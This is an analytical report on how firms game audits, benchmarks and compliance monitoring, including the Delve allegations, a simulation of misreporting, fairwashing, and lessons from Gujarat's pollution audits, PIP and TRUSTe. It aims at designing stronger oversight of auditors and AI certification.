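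OpenAI also revised five of the figures in its announcement after publishing it. Astra's listed hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% within hours, and Constantin reports that it later returned to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78%. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), OpenAI replied that most results vary by a few percentage points with the model version, harness and run, and that it had corrected the figures to give its best estimate and allow meaningful comparisons. That variation is real, but it matters much more for a rate that should be near zero, because a change of about two points that would be trivial for a score of 90% halves a hallucination rate of 4.2%.

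People found out about OpenAI's revisions because someone had archived the page. A reader who sees only a final score usually can't tell what produced it. Marie complains in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (2026) that developers often publish coding scores with very little information about the harness, prompts, tools or sampling.

### Fairwashing and discrimination-hacking

Researchers use the term "fairwashing" for making an unfair system look fair, often with a misleading explanation. Suppose a bank's model turns down many applicants from an ethnic minority because of their postcodes. An auditor asks how the model works, and the bank offers a simple set of rules about income and debt that reproduces 95% of its decisions. Many sets of rules may fit about equally well, so the bank can pick one that never mentions postcodes.

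An explanation's overall accuracy can hide where it fails. Say there are 1,000 applicants, 100 of them from the minority, and the rules differ from the model on 50 decisions. If 40 of those are minority applicants whom the model refused and the rules would have approved, the explanation is 95% accurate overall but only 60% accurate for the people the audit is meant to protect. An auditor can find this by checking the disagreements group by group. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a simple explanation of a complicated model always leaves something out.

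"Discrimination-hacking" means choosing the data or the model that gives the most favourable fairness result. Gerchick and colleagues, who cite work on it by Black, Gillis and Hall, compare it to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one that looks significant. For example, a lender could measure bias over three periods with four metrics, then publish the best of the twelve results. Each calculation would be correct, and an auditor who checked only the published one would find nothing wrong.

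### Fixing the test in advance

The best protection against this is for a firm to choose the data, groups, metric, pass mark and version before anyone sees a result, then publish every run. Suppose a firm promises to release a model only if it gives harmful answers to no more than 3 of 100 test prompts. A model that gives harmful answers 5% of the time has about a 26% chance of passing. If the firm can run five fresh sets of prompts and publish only the best result, the chance rises to about 77%. If it must publish all five, readers can see that the model gave, say, 25 harmful answers to 500 prompts.

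Singh and colleagues want the Arena to adopt a similar rule and keep every score permanently public, including those of private variants. For coding tests, Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include checks for leaked test answers, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaner set of problems. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits give the tool's version number and results at different cut-offs, and that employers keep old audits online. Some employers had replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Publishing a version number commits the firm to a claim that someone with access could check, though it doesn't prove that the firm deployed the version it tested.

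Full publication could reveal an unreleased product or discourage a developer from running extra tests. A regulator could reduce both problems by requiring full publication only for runs that a firm uses to show compliance, as long as the firm has to register those runs beforehand. Fixing the metric in advance can also commit everyone to a poor one. An auditor who discovers halfway through an audit that the employer interviews only the top 10% should report the ratio at that cut-off too, and state that it was added after the audit began.

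Many weak audits have innocent causes. Applicants may decline to give their race or sex, and small employers may have only a handful of applicants from some groups. Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (2024) also had serious trouble getting the data they needed, and worried that the vagueness of New York's law would let bad actors cherry-pick. Without enough data, an honest auditor can publish the range of possible results or conclude that the data can't answer the question. The law makes no provision for that conclusion, so an employer that wants to keep using its software needs an audit that reports numbers.

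## Automated evidence and continuous monitoring

Many firms now use software to collect their audit evidence. This can limit how much they select or embellish results, because data taken directly from a computer system is harder to rewrite than meeting minutes. But the software can also quickly fill a compliance file with meaningless records, and a firm that knows when an auditor will look can prepare for that day.

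### How compliance software works

The market for this software grew around SOC 2, an American report on how well a company protects its customers' data. Businesses often ask suppliers for one before buying cloud services or payroll processing. A certified public accountant (CPA) examines the supplier's controls, such as limits on who can open the customer database, and gives an opinion on whether they work. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for these examinations. In the Journal of Accountancy article *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, stresses that SOC 2 is not a certification and should give as much assurance as a financial audit.

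A company that buys compliance software first links it to the company's own systems through connectors, which are small programs with permission to read settings. A connector might query the staff directory, the cloud account or the code repository. Suppose a control requires two-step login for all 200 employees. The connector fetches the list of accounts and checks whether each has two-step login turned on. If all do, the software marks the control as passed on its dashboard and saves the result with the time. It can repeat the check every day.

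Many controls can't be checked by reading a system setting. For these, the software offers templates, such as a prewritten security policy, or forms where staff describe a meeting or upload a screenshot. The dashboard may mark these controls as passed only because somebody submitted a form.

The auditor then gets access to the whole package and, according to the audit firm Linford & Co, can collect evidence directly from the tool, so the company doesn't have to gather it by hand. Most vendors can't give the opinion themselves because they aren't CPA firms. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, some have therefore built networks of accounting firms, often small ones, to do the examinations.

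### What an automatic check can establish

A connector can reliably check whether a setting is on or a file exists, but not whether anyone did careful work. This limitation matters more for AI than for ordinary security because so much of AI risk management depends on judgement.

| Requirement | What the software can read | What it can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| A second engineer reviews each change to the model's code | The system blocks a change until a second person approves it | Whether that person read the change |
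| The firm tests for bias before each release | A test ran on 3 May and passed | Whether it covered the people most at risk |
| A person checks each refusal the model recommends | Someone opened the case and clicked "confirm" | Whether that person would ever have disagreed |

An auditor can sometimes tell from timing data that a reviewer didn't read a change. Nobody can read a 600-line change in the four seconds before approving it. But an approval after forty minutes doesn't prove that the reviewer thought about the change, and staff who know their reviews are timed can leave the window open before approving.

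A dashboard also covers only the systems the firm has connected. A firm with one well-maintained cloud account and one neglected account could connect only the first and show a perfect score. To find the neglected one, the auditor needs a list of accounts from another source, such as the cloud provider's bills.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, promised that AI could make companies compliant in days. Inc. reports that it raised $32 million in July 2025 at a valuation of $300 million. In March 2026 an anonymous author who worked for a Delve customer accused the start-up of faking compliance. The allegations concern SOC 2 and the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, not AI standards.

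*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) describes what DeepDelver's company and other customers found on the platform. A new customer could immediately publish a "trust page", which shows buyers a company's security measures. The page for DeepDelver's company listed a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) and data recovery exercises, neither of which had happened. The list was the same after the company finished the whole process.

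DeepDelver alleges that the forms in Delve's platform came already filled in, so customers could adopt ten default risks as their risk assessment, three ready-made incidents as their security exercise, and minutes of board meetings that never took place. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and that audit firms then signed them.

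Much of the case rests on a leaked collection of reports. DeepDelver found near-identical wording in 493 of the 494. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* repeats the figure and adds that these reports shared a typing error.

Delve denies the allegations. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, said the posts relied on "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context", according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* states that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue every final report, and that customers may choose their own auditor. The company says the pre-filled minutes and policies are templates that customers are responsible for reviewing and correcting. It also argues that reports naturally resemble one another when many companies adopt the same standard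 controls.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as a template. Meeting minutes with blanks for the date, the people present and their decisions are a template, but minutes that already record a decision become a false record once somebody signs them without holding the meeting. Delve is right that the customer signs, and DeepDelver concedes that the author's company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. The customer therefore shares the blame, but a vendor that supplies minutes with the decision already filled in makes it very easy to sign a false record.

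The similar wording is weaker evidence than the number 493 makes it seem. Two companies that both require two-step login can reasonably describe it in the same words, and a shared typing error shows only that the reports had a common source. Delve doesn't dispute that, and says it uses templates that auditors provide. Identical risks, sample sizes and test results would be much harder to explain, because a payroll processor and a maker of voice software don't face the same risks.

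By Delve's own account, a draft report also exists before the auditor runs independent tests. That may be harmless, because a company normally writes the description of its own system for a SOC 2 report and can do so early. But a draft that already contained the auditor's findings would be a serious problem.

### What followed

Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, dropped the company. Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar described this as "parting ways", according to The Tech. Kocalar said Delve was "not going anywhere", and the company offered every customer a free re-audit and penetration test from April 2026, as Infinity Compliance reports. A re-audit can reassure a customer's buyers only if the new auditor collects fresh evidence instead of starting from the same forms.

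IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that customers that relied on flawed certifications may face liability and regulatory scrutiny. *SOC Compliance Tools Under Scrutiny* (2026), from the accounting firm AAFCPAs, also describes a general loss of confidence in compliance reports, which hurts suppliers who paid for a proper examination.

The AICPA responded with a notice in its *System and Organization Controls* that it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. It promises to act against members who failed to follow professional standards, and it can refer unlicensed auditors to state boards of accountancy. Its powers over its members don't extend to a software company.

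### The accountants' warnings

The AICPA had been worried about these tools for years. According to Linford & Co, it published guidance on them in June 2021. It released a new version, AICPA's *FAQs* (2026), on 31 March. The accounting firm Grant Thornton describes an AICPA alert that some vendors' websites listed auditors who did not appear to be licensed CPA firms.

A month before the Delve allegations, Journal of Accountancy quoted Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, on reports from high-volume providers: "You can compare any five of their reports, and they're all exactly the same". O'Brien has a stake in this because Schellman competes with those providers, but the AICPA soon recommended comparing reports in almost exactly this way.

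Accounting firms in the United States undergo peer review, in which an outside accountant checks a sample of their work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes guidance from May 2026 that checking one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If the timetable looks unreasonable or other warning signs appear, the reviewer may select about five examinations led by different partners and compare them with one another and with the previous year's reports. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes or test procedures suggest that the firm never adapted its work to the client. The reviewer can then conclude that the examinations broke professional standards, and the firm may have to change its procedures or pay for an outside review.

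Comparing reports from different companies reveals copying that can't be seen in a single report. A list of ten sensible risks looks like a company's own assessment until the same ten appear in another company's report. Most buyers can't make this comparison because SOC 2 reports go only to a restricted set of readers, and a small buyer may have just one. A large bank with hundreds of suppliers could do it with the reports it already has.

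The institute also warned auditors about their contracts with software vendors. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists terms that can threaten an auditor's independence, such as a deadline set by the vendor, a vendor's right to sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client, or a package price that includes the audit. Some contracts forbid the auditor to "disparage" the vendor, which could stop an auditor from telling a client that the tool's evidence is inadequate. Others make the auditor pay the vendor for access to evidence. An honest auditor bound by such terms might still have too little time or information to find a problem.

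Pawlicki also says that the AICPA fully supports technology that makes examinations more efficient, and that most companies hire credible auditors. She objects to vendors that allegedly promise a clean opinion and draft a standard report for an accountant who takes no part in the examination.

### Why the same products now cover AI

Delve's listing on Amazon's AWS Marketplace includes ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework alongside SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001. Its competitor Thoropass also covers ISO/IEC 42001. According to *Thoropass*, a promotional profile by YesPress, customers can collect evidence once and reuse it for several certifications.

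Because the two ISO standards share a layout, a vendor that already holds a customer's training records, supplier list and internal audit plan for one standard has much of the evidence needed for the other. The customer pays for only one platform, and the same auditor may be able to check both standards.

The remaining part is about AI, above all the impact assessment, and no connector can read it from a settings page. A hurried customer has most reason to accept a template here. "The model may produce biased results" would suit almost any product, much like the default risks that DeepDelver describes. This does not show that anyone has misused these products to obtain an AI certificate, but it gives an auditor reason to spend less time on the green marks and more on the impact assessment.

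### Monitoring over many rounds

A system can change after it is certified, so regulators also want evidence over time. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them for as long as they are in use. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulate how a firm might game this kind of monitoring.

The simulation has 12 rounds, one for each half-yearly report over six years. In each round, the firm reports a rate and the number of cases behind it. If the auditor chooses to audit that round, it learns the true rate and flags the report if the difference between the reported and true rates is too large to be explained by chance.

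Suppose a lender that uses AI to score applicants must report what share of complaints its staff settle within a week. The true share is 45%, but the lender reports 50%, an overstatement of 0.05. The auditor's tolerance depends on the reported rate *p* and the number of cases *n*:

tolerance = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the report covers 1,000 complaints, the square root is about 0.0158 and the tolerance is 0.031. The overstatement is larger than the tolerance, so the auditor flags it. If the report covers only 100 complaints, the square root is 0.05 and the tolerance is 0.098, so the same overstatement passes.

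The wider tolerance is reasonable for an honest firm, since a count of 100 complaints can easily be off by five by chance. But the lender decides how many complaints to include. Leaving out 900 of them makes its figure too imprecise to challenge and gives the auditor no information about the people left out.

Burnat and Davidson tried five patterns of misreporting. The table shows how each fared when the auditor checked every third round.

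| Pattern | What the firm reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed overstatement | The true rate plus 0.05 | Auditor catches it at the first audit |
| Choosing the best figure | The highest of five estimates | Auditor usually catches it early |
| Delay | The rate from two rounds before | Auditor catches it much later on average |
| Shrinking sample | The true rate plus 0.05, based on 100 cases instead of 1,000, whenever the true rate is below 0.40 | Auditor never catches it |
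| Lying between audits | The truth in audited rounds, and the true rate plus 0.05 in the others | Auditor never catches it |

(The result for the shrinking sample comes from runs that start with a true rate of 0.30, so that the firm uses the trick in every round.)

The five audit policies were a check every third round, the same check with a minimum of 500 cases, a single audit, four audits in random rounds, and escalation. Under escalation, the auditor plans two audits but checks every later round after seeing a gap of more than 0.04.

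The 500-case minimum exposes the shrinking sample at the first audit, because the auditor flags any report based on fewer cases. A lower minimum would also work in the lender's case, because at a reported rate of 0.5 the tolerance drops below 0.05 once a report covers 385 complaints. But any fixed minimum also flags honest firms with few cases. A small lender with only 100 complaints would fail however carefully it counted them, so a regulator would need to let such firms combine several periods or use another kind of evidence.

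A minimum sample doesn't stop the lender from lying between audits. If the auditor checks rounds 3, 6, 9 and 12, the lender can report its true rate in those four and overstate it by five percentage points in the other eight, with 1,000 complaints in every round. The auditor sees large samples and no gap. Over the eight unaudited rounds, the overstatement is equivalent to wrongly reporting 8 × 1,000 × 0.05 = 400 complaints as settled on time.

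Escalation doesn't help here either, because the auditor never sees anything suspicious. With the shrinking sample, the auditor notices the gap and escalates to eight rounds of checks in all, but never formally flags a report because the rule judges each set of 100 cases separately. Pooling the eight reports would give the auditor 800 cases and a tolerance of about 0.033 at the rates in this part of the simulation, which would be enough to expose the overstatement.

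### Keeping the schedule private

Random audit dates make no difference if the firm knows them in advance. When Burnat and Davidson told the simulated firm which four random rounds would be audited, it lied in the other rounds and escaped detection in all 30 runs. When they kept the dates private, the firm could no longer know when to lie, so they tested two other strategies. One firm overstated its rate in every round, and the other guessed four audit dates and told the truth only in those rounds. The auditor caught both in all 30 runs.

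The second firm had almost no chance of escaping, because it had to guess exactly which four of the 12 rounds would be audited, and there are 495 possible combinations. A more cautious firm would do much better. If the lender overstated its rate in only one half-yearly round, four random audits would miss that round two times out of three. If it did so in two rounds, it would still escape about 42% of the time. A private schedule is therefore much better at catching a firm that overstates its rate regularly than one that does so once.

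More frequent audits would catch more of these, but they would also raise more false alarms. In runs with an honest firm whose figures varied by chance, an auditor who made four regular checks flagged at least one report 16.5% of the time. A stricter threshold reduced this to 4%, but the auditor then took an average of 1.5 rounds longer to detect the firm that chose its best figure. A dashboard would make the problem worse, because a daily check with a 5% false alarm rate would flag an honest firm about 18 times a year, and its staff might start to ignore the alerts.

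The simulation can't show how common these tricks are, because its data are synthetic and Burnat and Davidson chose some of the settings, including the tenfold cut in sample size, to make the tricks work. The simulated firm gains nothing by lying and loses nothing when the auditor catches it, so the results don't show which pattern a real firm would prefer or whether the threat of an audit would deter it from lying. Field studies of surprise inspections are better evidence on deterrence.

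The auditor in the simulation also learns the true rate exactly, which few real auditors do. A real auditor who sees only the firm's dashboard has nothing to compare the report with. To find the lender's overstatement, that auditor would need the original complaints, including the ones the lender left out.

### When automation improves the evidence

Part of DeepDelver's complaint about Delve was that it automated too little, although the case is sometimes taken as a warning against automation. DeepDelver alleges that most of the platform's "integrations" were merely forms for uploading screenshots. Delve says it supports more than 120 automated integrations. A few of DeepDelver's colleagues had laptops without disk encryption, and DeepDelver says Delve approved the company's compliance with US health privacy law anyway. A working connector could have reported those laptops on the first day.

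Software can also check every item, while a person has to take a sample. Suppose a firm has 1,000 laptops and 20 are unencrypted. An auditor who inspects 25 at random has about a 60% chance of seeing none of the 20. A connector that reads all 1,000 will find all 20, and can repeat the check the next morning at almost no cost. This is valuable to small firms, which might otherwise spend weeks gathering screenshots or go without an audit.

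Readings that come straight from a system are also harder to backdate. A manager can write a year's worth of minutes the night before an audit. To fake a year of daily readings, the manager would have to alter the stored records or feed the connector false data from the start, as some factories have done with pollution monitors. Frequent readings make it harder for a firm to comply only around a known audit date. If a firm turned on encryption just before its yearly audit, it could pass the inspection, but the log would show that encryption had been off for months.

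These advantages depend on who controls the records. If the firm or the software vendor can edit old readings, the timestamps prove little. An auditor can ask for a log of edits, take some readings directly from the firm's systems, and inspect a few laptops by hand to see whether the connector reported them correctly.

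## How auditors are chosen, paid and checked

An auditor who asks for an edit log or inspects laptops by hand may find something that makes the client lose its certificate. But the client usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next time. In every audit market known to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*), the audited party hired the auditor directly.

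An example with invented numbers shows how this can affect an auditor's judgement. Suppose a certification body will earn a profit of £30,000 from a client over three years, and will lose that client if it refuses a certificate. Its accreditation is worth £1 million. If a false approval carries a 1% chance of losing the accreditation, the expected loss is £10,000, so the body is better off approving the client. At 5%, the expected loss is £50,000 and it is better off refusing. It breaks even at 3%. A larger body with an accreditation worth £10 million would already be better off refusing at 1%, because it has more to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that markets with a few large auditors give better incentives for this reason, but add that recent American history suggests size is not enough without public oversight.

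The client's own staff may also have money at stake. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who worked with AI at companies in Ireland and the UK. Interviewees said bonuses often depended on company objectives such as getting systems certified, and that this rewarded doing the bare minimum or even lying. Some described talks with auditors before the official findings of audits such as those for ISO/IEC 27001, which let the company settle matters before anything entered the audit trail. Such talks can be innocent, since an auditor may need to check facts before writing them down. None of the 15 worked as an auditor, and only two raised financial pressure on auditors to sign off, so the interviews show that some insiders distrust the arrangement but not how often it corrupts a result.

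Even the term "third party" can hide the conflict of interest. ISO calls certification a "third-party" activity because the certification body is neither the firm nor its customer. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira et al., 2024) calls an auditor under contract to the developer a second party, and reserves "third party" for people with no such contract, such as regulators, journalists and independent researchers. A firm can therefore truthfully advertise a third-party audit by an auditor the paper would class as a second party, which risks "audit washing".

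### What accreditation tests

Accreditation is the main check on certification bodies. A national accreditation body examines their procedures and staff records and watches some of their auditors at work. Each EU country has only one accreditation body, which may not operate for profit, so a certification body can't easily choose a lenient one.

Accreditation bodies assess certifiers of management systems against ISO/IEC 17021-1, which lists the client's payment as a potential threat to impartiality. The standard allows clients to pay their certifiers but includes rules meant to limit the payment's influence. For example, a certifier may not sell consultancy on the systems it certifies, and someone other than the auditor must decide whether to grant the certificate.

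In July 2025 ISO/IEC (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for bodies that certify AI management systems. The final draft, which ISO/IEC completed that January, contains these safeguards:

- **Consulting.** A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk.
- **Internal audits.** It may not carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name such as "assessment".
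- **Competence.** The audit team must between them understand AI, the relevant law, the client's business and the kind of system involved, such as image recognition or fraud detection.
- **Insurance.** The certification body needs insurance or similar cover in proportion to its clients' turnover. This covers failures in certification, not harm from a defective AI product.

The standard also has a binding annex on audit time. In the draft, the calculation starts from the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, which makes it harder for auditors to win clients by offering unrealistically short audits.

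The ban on advice forbids some remarks that differ only slightly from ones it allows. An auditor may visit beforehand to settle the scope and see whether the client is ready, and may point out opportunities for improvement during the audit, but may not recommend a specific solution. For example, an auditor could tell a client that its bias tests omit older applicants, but not which testing package to buy.

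ISO (2025) promotes the standard as one that "ensures" certification bodies have the necessary competence and rigour, but the standard's own wording is weaker: its requirements "support the demonstration" of competence, consistency and reliability. Accreditation can establish that a certification body is able to do a good audit. It is much weaker evidence that a particular audit was truthful, because the accreditation body doesn't normally repeat the auditor's tests. Auditors may also work more carefully when they know an assessor is watching. Even with accreditation, the client still chooses and pays the certification body.

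### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. It had appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to audit its quality system, as EU law on medical devices required. The French authorities established in 2010 that PIP had used industrial silicone, and a French court later convicted PIP's founder of fraud.

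Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed after the discovery. PIP was by then insolvent, so she sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that if TÜV had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices, it would have discovered that PIP was not using an approved silicone.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take every step needed to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies were involved to protect patients, but left national law to determine when patients could claim damages.

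This arrangement is weak because auditors have to investigate only once they have evidence of a problem, and they are less likely to find any if they never check the invoices. A notified body could do more than the law required, but extra checks cost money, and a manufacturer could switch to a cheaper competitor. The patients the audit was meant to protect had no say in choosing the auditor.

National courts disagreed about TÜV's liability. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a court in Toulon found TÜV liable to French victims in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it. That ruling led to years of appeals. German courts had rejected the claims they heard before the case went to the EU's judges. TÜV has maintained that PIP deceived it too, and nothing in the judgment suggests that its fee influenced its findings. A state-appointed auditor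 with equally narrow duties might also have missed the silicone.

### The TRUSTe privacy seal

TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites displayed to reassure visitors. Benjamin Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than sites without it. Adverse selection occurs when the customers who most want a product are the ones its seller should be most wary of. A dubious website may gain more from a seal than a well-known shop does, so dubious sites will be keen to buy a seal that is easy to get.

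Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software automatically visited websites, gave each sign-up form a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads on a test computer to look for spyware. Of 924 popular sites with the TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by these measures, compared with 2.5% of some 528,000 sites without it. An untrustworthy site was therefore more than twice as likely as a trustworthy one to hold the seal, so a visitor who saw it should have become slightly more suspicious.

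Complex sites have more features that can fail a test, which might have explained the gap. But it persisted when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms. The problem also seemed to grow over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by the later tests, against 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. (Edelman had no data on how the sites had behaved in earlier years, so this assumes that they had not changed.)

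TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study. It said that about 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, that every certified site had to make changes first, and that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. It also said that one of the four sites Edelman had singled out had never held the seal and was on its member list by mistake. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. He also acknowledged that SiteAdvisor tested for things that TRUSTe's rules did not cover, so a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still qualify. The rules may have left out much of what visitors thought the seal meant, so the finding doesn't show that TRUSTe ignored them.

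A rival seal, BBBOnLine, did better. Only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, about 1%, although the sample was too small to rule out luck. BBBOnLine also charged the sites it certified, so payment by the client doesn't make a seal worthless. But it required membership of a local business bureau and examined applicants in more detail, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. This scrutiny was slow, and BBBOnLine built up a backlog, certified few sites and eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

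In November 2014 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe told the public it recertified every site each year but failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. Under the final order, which the FTC (2015) approved in March 2015, TRUSTe had to pay $200,000 and keep fuller records of its children's privacy programme for ten years.

According to *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014), the company said it had missed less than 10% of the reviews due, and that these were for clients with multiyear contracts, most of whom it reviewed every other year. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reports that TRUSTe's chief executive expressed regret but called the problems isolated. Consumer groups thought the payment, which came to less than $200 per missed review, was far too low to deter anyone. MediaPost's *TRUSTe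 Finalizes Settlement With FTC* quotes the agency's reply that the sum was a significant portion of what clients had paid for those reviews. If so, TRUSTe may have kept part of the money for reviews it never did.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of a remedy comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the old arrangement, a plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and sent the results to the plant and the state regulator.

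This system already had safeguards much like those for AI certificates today. The regulator certified each audit team, checked its technical qualifications and renewed its status every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not stay with a plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to audit.

The safeguards didn't produce honest reports. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost the auditor about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it barely looked at them.

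Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a new system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it and left the rest under the old one. The table shows the four changes and why the researchers doubted that any one of them would work alone.

| Change | How it worked | How people could get round it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The plant had to accept the auditor it was given | It could pay too little for proper tests, or bribe the auditor |
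| Payment from a central pool | Every auditor received 45,000 rupees per plant, whatever the result | The plant could still look for a lenient auditor |
| Backchecks | Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditor's readings, unannounced | A reputation for leniency would still win the auditor clients |
| Pay for accuracy, in the second year only | The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000 | It can't work without backchecks to measure accuracy |

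A 20% backcheck rate is enough to make repeated lying risky. If an auditor falsifies ten readings, there is an 89% chance that engineers will repeat at least one of them.

Duflo and colleagues also sent engineers to plants under the old system to measure how truthful the auditors were. Auditors there reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the engineers found only 19%. A false reading in that range is convenient because it passes without looking suspiciously good.

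Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%, but did not end false reporting. Auditors still reported 39% of plants as just under the particulate limit, while the engineers found 14% in that range.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they too reported more violations at plants under the new one. These firms told the truth more often where doing so would not lose them business, so the improvement did not depend on replacing bad auditors with good ones.

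About six months after the last audits, emissions from plants under the new system were also 0.21 standard deviations lower than those from other plants (a standard deviation measures the typical spread between readings). Most of this came from a fall of 0.30 in water pollution, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the overall reduction shrank to 0.11.

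The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters. Plants just over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was slightly above the limit, compared with more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit.

### Which change did the work

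Every plant in the new system got the same package of changes, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Testing the changes separately would have required many more plants. Some changes might also have had no effect alone, and separate tests would then have missed the benefit of combining them.

Paying auditors for accuracy may have made their reports more accurate. When this pay began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new system and did not jump elsewhere. But this compares one year with the next, so something else might have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that backchecks help, since auditors working under the old system reported more accurately after engineers had unexpectedly backchecked one of their plants.

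The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers assigned the auditors and raised the money for their fees. Duflo and colleagues warn that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors. They very tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300.

### What carries over to AI

Random assignment needs a pool of qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more wanted to take part than the experiment needed. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes certification of AI management systems as a new market. Far fewer people can assess the most capable AI models than can measure water pollution. If only three organisations are qualified, a developer can guess which one will be assigned and may already employ some of them as consultants. Random assignment would still stop the developer from dismissing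 an auditor over a bad report.

Secrecy is another obstacle to backchecks, because they give a second group of outsiders access to the model, its data or the firm's records. The backcheckers could work on the firm's premises under the same confidentiality rules as the auditor. The firm would also have to keep a copy of the version the auditor examined, since a model may change within days.

The hardest problem is that backcheckers often can't re-measure what an AI audit reports, as they can with a pollution reading. They can, however, rerun a safety test on the saved model or recalculate a bias statistic from the same data. Recalculating would have caught the ratios above 1 in New York's bias audits.

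Whether an impact assessment is adequate is a matter of judgement, so two honest auditors may disagree, as the two researchers who scored the White House commitments sometimes did. A regulator that punished every disagreement would punish honest auditors, but it could check whether the disagreements tend to favour the client. Suppose a backchecker reviews 20 of an auditor's judgements and disagrees with five. If honest differences are equally likely to go either way, the chance that all five favour the client is about 3%. One such result may be bad luck, but the same pattern across several clients would be good evidence of leniency. In Gujarat, too, the auditors' leniency showed in errors that tended to favour the plants.

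Truthful audits also have to matter to someone with power over the firm. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, but a firm that fails an ISO/IEC 42001 audit loses a voluntary certificate, and New York's hiring law sets no limit on how biased an audited hiring tool may be. Better auditors would give the public more accurate information in both cases, but the Gujarat results suggest that firms reduce harm mainly when they expect a serious penalty.

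### Proposals for overseeing AI auditors

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji and colleagues, 2022) draws lessons for AI from audits in other fields. As Hartmann and colleagues summarise them, anyone designing an audit system must decide what to audit, how independent the auditors are, what powers they have, what professional standards they must meet, and when they audit and what happens afterwards. The paper favours a public board to accredit and oversee AI auditors. The United States created a similar board for financial auditors in 2002, after the Enron scandal. That board decides who may audit listed companies and can investigate and fine those auditors, but the companies still choose and pay them.

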